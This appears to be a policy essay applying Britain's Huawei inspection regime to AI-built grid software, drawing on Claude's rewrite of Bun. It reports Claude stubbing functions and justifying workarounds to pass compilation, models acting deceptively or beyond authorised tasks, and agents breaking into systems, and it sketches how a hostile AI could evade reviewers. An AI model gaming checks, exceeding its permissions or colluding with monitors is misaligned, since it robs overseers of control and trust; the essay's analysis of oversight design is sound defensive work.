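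The NCSC wanted to trace each piece of Huawei's software back to the person who wrote it, but Huawei could not provide this. AI projects can keep more traceable records. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports 6,778 separately recorded changes, and the corrections it shows are labelled with the review that led to them. The grid company could demand a similar record of which model made each change, on whose instructions, and who checked it.

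Inspection is much harder if the control system contains a trained AI model that forecasts demand or sends commands while the grid is running. The company can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the installed model is the one its testers examined, but this does not reveal what the model will do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), pointed out in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that engineers could trace traditional software's behaviour to specific code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the company cannot be sure it is using the same model from one day to the next.

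### How many inspectors would it take?

Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under one engineer, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

The Banbury centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. The table shows how they would have managed with a program of Bun's size if they had all done nothing but read code. The reading speeds are assumptions. At 200 lines a day, an inspector can think about each line, while at 5,000 they are skimming with the help of software. The last column allows for the AI working at weekends.

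| Lines read per inspector per day | Working days for 39 inspectors to read it once | Inspectors needed to keep pace with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69 | 341 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 14 |

These figures are fairly encouraging for a single project, though they may be too low. The finished translation added just over a million lines to Bun's files, almost twice the number used in the table's calculation.

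Another estimate comes from the centre's record in 2019, when it completed 42 product evaluations, or about one per employee. An AI team working at the speed of the Bun project could finish 33 programs a year, which would take up almost four-fifths of the centre's capacity. A hundred such teams would produce 3,300 programs a year, and checking them at the centre's 2019 rate would take about 3,060 inspectors. Hiring that many could be slow, since the centre once needed nine months to gain eight recruits.

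The comparison is rough, because Sumner's AI had an existing program to copy and a large set of tests to pass, and designing a new grid system would probably take longer. Huawei's products also included hardware. But the difference is so large that it would remain after correcting for these factors. A country could pay people to inspect a few important AI-built systems, but not everything that AI might build.

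Inspectors could read only a sample. If they read a random 5% of the code, and a bad habit appears in 50 separate places, their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a hidden function occupies a single place, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure carelessness, but it is unlikely to find sabotage.

The grid company could also refuse to install code faster than its inspectors can clear it. Britain came close to such a rule. When Huawei began redesigning its hardware in 2019 because of American sanctions, the HCSEC Oversight Board warned that the extra inspection work might limit how many Huawei products Britain could use. This approach would be safe, but the grid company would lose much of the speed that made the AI attractive.

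### Inspectors made of the same model

AI systems could inspect the infrastructure that AI builds. The human analysts who examined Huawei's equipment in Banbury already relied on software that scanned all of it, and the Oversight Board said they could not have done the work effectively without that software.

Sumner relied mainly on other copies of Claude to check the work, at least two for each piece. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious faults, including plausible-looking code that would have released the same piece of memory twice. Sumner also had more than a million automatic checks written for the original program, and the new version passed all of them before he adopted it.

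Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team later fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Claude put a necessary instruction inside a check that the finished version leaves out, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. Perhaps the reviewers missed these faults because they shared the writer's blind spots, but human reviewers comparing two nearly identical passages might easily have missed them too.

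At one stage Claude made parts of the program compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and it wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner noticed this while reading its output and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours. The reviewers were useful, but they worked better because a person was watching them.

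A second copy of Claude resembles a second Huawei employee who has never met the first. It has no stake in the work under review, but it has the same origin. Suppose each reviewer normally misses a hidden fault 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it only 1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the fault exploits a weakness shared by every copy. The chance that both miss it becomes

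0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

With ten copies of the same reviewer, the chance that they all miss a flaw is still about 5%, however carefully each one reads. If the second reviewer comes from another developer, and the chance of a shared weakness falls to 1%, the chance of a miss is about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a buyer should pay for a different kind of reviewer before adding more copies of the same one.

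Nadella recommends using models to test each other, but warns that a company may have one opaque model monitoring another inside an opaque system, which he calls "nested black boxes". He wants the evidence about a system to be independent of the model that controls it. For the grid company, this means that the AI that wrote the software should not write its tests or keep its logs. A regulator could choose the inspectors and charge the electricity industry for them. This would avoid the arrangement at Banbury, where the supplier owned the inspector.

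The grid company's inspectors should also run on software that the builder didn't write. An inspector that runs on the builder's code could inherit a hidden fault from it, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. For example, Claude Code, the tool that engineers use to put Claude to work on software, has run on the translated version of Bun since June 2026, though nobody suggests that Claude hid anything there.

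The company can also test its AI inspectors by having people plant faults in the software and counting how many the inspectors report. An inspector that was protecting the builder could pass only by telling the planted faults from the builder's own, which would be difficult if people imitated the builder's style. But the test would fail if the builder marked its work in a way that only the inspector recognised.

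### Keeping the AI away from the switches

Britain kept Huawei out of the core of its networks, and the grid company could likewise keep the AI away from functions that could directly cause a blackout. These include the commands that open high-voltage switches, the devices that disconnect a faulty line, and the system that controls which staff can log in. The NCSC judged logging and backup systems case by case, but the company should probably keep the AI away from them too, since it would need them to recover from an attack.

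The AI's software could still send requests, but a separate program would check each one against fixed limits and reject any that would, for example, overload a line. Nadella makes a similar proposal for companies in general, and traces it to a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions. The checking program could be small. One inspector reading 200 lines a day could read 10,000 lines in ten weeks. Engineers had produced full mathematical proofs for programs of about that size even before AI made proofs easier to produce.

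An AI that can only give advice may still have a great deal of influence. Suppose it forecasts demand of 30 gigawatts for a winter evening, the company arranges that much supply plus 2 gigawatts in reserve, and actual demand is 33 gigawatts. The company is then a gigawatt short and has to cut customers off, although every command stayed within its limits. Staff who have received good forecasts for years will have stopped questioning them, so the company needs a second forecast from a source independent of the AI. Australian officials similarly doubted that confining Huawei to the edge of a 5G network would be enough.

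Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella also demands that an authorised person always be able to stop a model mid-task. An office that does this may lose an afternoon's work, but stopping a model in a control room could cause the blackout that the company was trying to prevent. The brake is therefore useful there only if people or another system can take over within seconds.

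### What should a cap count?

The 35% limit on Huawei would be much too high for the grid. When some mobile masts fail, the others usually keep working, but an electricity grid is so connected that losing too much of it at once can bring down the rest. Suppose that demand is 40 gigawatts and the grid can survive the sudden loss of 2. A 35% share would let the AI's software disconnect 14 gigawatts. To keep a failure survivable, the company would have to limit the software to about 5% of supply, or divide it into parts that cannot fail together.

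An AI's share is also harder to measure. Britain could count Huawei's base stations because Huawei had made them. But ten software companies, each with a tenth of the market for grid software, might all have used the same model to write their products. A cap on each company would then not limit the model's share. Suppliers would have to disclose which models wrote their code, and the regulator would have to add up each model's share. The regulator should probably look beyond electricity too, since the same model might have written the software for the phone network that engineers need during a blackout.

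### A second source, and people who can do the repairs

In 4G networks, the NCSC expected operators to use two suppliers, with about half of the equipment from each, but it did not consider every second supplier acceptable. According to Lightwave's *UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns use of ZTE equipment*, the agency judged that it could not mitigate the risks from ZTE. A press report suggested that this was because of the danger of adding a second Chinese supplier to networks that already used Huawei. By the same reasoning, an older version of the same AI would be a poor second supplier for the grid company.

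A second source is also useful when nobody is hostile. For a time in 2026, engineers could not use Fable, the Claude model behind the Bun translation, because the American government had imposed export controls, as Gergely reported in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Bun did not need Fable to run. Nor would a grid need an AI that had only written its software, but if the AI also ran the grid, a decision in another country could leave the control room without it overnight.

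After banning Huawei from 5G, Britain tried to create more alternatives. The UK Government's *5G Diversification Strategy* acknowledged that removing the company risked leaving Britain "overly reliant on too few suppliers". It proposed supporting existing suppliers, attracting new ones and speeding up the use of open interfaces, which let equipment from different companies work together. The grid company could likewise publish the formats in which its control room communicates with switches and power stations, so that a replacement would be compatible.

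AI makes this rule much cheaper to follow than it was for phone operators, because a second control program takes mostly computer time, while a second radio network needs its own masts and antennas. If each version cost about as much as the Bun translation, the grid company could have rival models write two from the same specification for about $330,000. One could run the grid while the other calculated what it would have done, and staff could investigate when the results differed. Integration and testing would cost far more, and the two models might share some faults, but the company would have a backup.

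Engineers must also be able to repair the system without its builder. Sumner had Claude keep the new code close to the old so that his team could maintain Bun, and he reported that anyone who understood the original could understand the translation. But people had written the original. If an AI designs the grid software from scratch, no engineer starts with that knowledge, and the AI's written explanations are reliable only to the extent that it is honest and careful.

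For a few weeks each year, the company's engineers could practise diagnosing faults and installing corrections without the AI that built the system, perhaps with help from another developer's model. If they failed, the company would learn that it depended on the AI while it still had time to act. The drills would be expensive, and after several uneventful years managers would want to cancel them.

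### When to stop buying

In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying Huawei's new 5G equipment because it expected to lose the ability to inspect that equipment. The grid company could decide in advance what would count as losing the ability to inspect the AI's work. It might stop accepting updates when the amount of unread code passed a fixed limit, when the AI's written reasoning became unreadable, or when the AI recognised tests so nearly always that they were no longer informative. Nadella calls readable reasoning non-negotiable but adds that nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful.

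A limit set in advance is easier to enforce than a judgment made under pressure. By the time inspection fails, the company will have trained its engineers on the system and budgeted for the savings, and each new update will seem only slightly harder to check than the last.

Stopping is also harder with software than with antennas. An old antenna works much as it did before, but hackers may have just discovered a flaw in an old program. Britain allowed emergency fixes to Huawei's equipment without prior evaluation, and the grid company would need a similar exception. A hostile builder could exploit that exception by leaving a flaw for outsiders to find and then supplying the urgent repair. The company should therefore accept emergency changes only if they are small and reversible, and have inspectors read them within days.

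### Would buyers obey such rules?

In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was slowing the release of its next model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. The company had also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

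At the end of that month OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reported that it could also do more complex work with less human help. That ability would make an AI builder attractive, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling the release.

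But OpenAI's decision as a seller is weak evidence of what a customer would do if offered a model. One customer, the American defence department, did refuse a model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the department affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on 3 September. Semafor connects the ban with official scrutiny of what the model could do, which is a different concern from whether it would stay loyal to its users.

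In his essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that buyers should treat even a good model as a possible insider threat and limit its access, as they already do with powerful employees. He insists that a developer's assurances do not relieve a customer of responsibility. He advises companies to contain these models but does not suggest doing without them. Microsoft sells security software, so it stands to gain if customers take his advice.

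The Huawei record gives some reason for hope. Australia, Britain and Sweden turned away a capable, inexpensive supplier without public proof that it had betrayed anyone. Britain accepted a large bill and a slower 5G rollout. These governments understood that proof might come too late, and they acted against the wishes of many of the companies that had to pay. OpenAI likewise acted on test results, before GPT-6.1 Astra had reached any customers.

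The same events seem less reassuring given how easy the refusals were. Britain bought from Huawei for about fifteen years and excluded it from 5G only after American sanctions had changed the products. It could also buy from Nokia and Ericsson instead. In fibre access, where only Nokia would have been left, Britain kept allowing new Huawei equipment for a time. OpenAI also had an alternative when it cancelled GPT-6.1, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

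OpenAI was under outside pressure too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. A patient hostile AI would avoid such incidents, giving buyers less reason to be careful.

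The doubtful reading seems stronger when an AI has no close rival. The British government and OpenAI each refused a product when they had another that would do most of the same work. Neither case shows what a buyer would do if refusing meant going without. A country may face that choice if its neighbours are using AI to build power stations at a fraction of the usual cost.

Voluntary rules would probably fail even earlier. Ian Levy of the NCSC wrote that "telecoms security doesn't pay", as Tech Monitor reported. A national grid company is better placed than a phone operator because it usually has no competitor that could undercut it by skipping inspections. Its regulator could make the rules compulsory and let the company recover the cost through electricity bills. This arrangement would be harder to maintain after ten years without an incident, when customers could see the cost of the inspectors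 on their bills but not what the inspectors had prevented.
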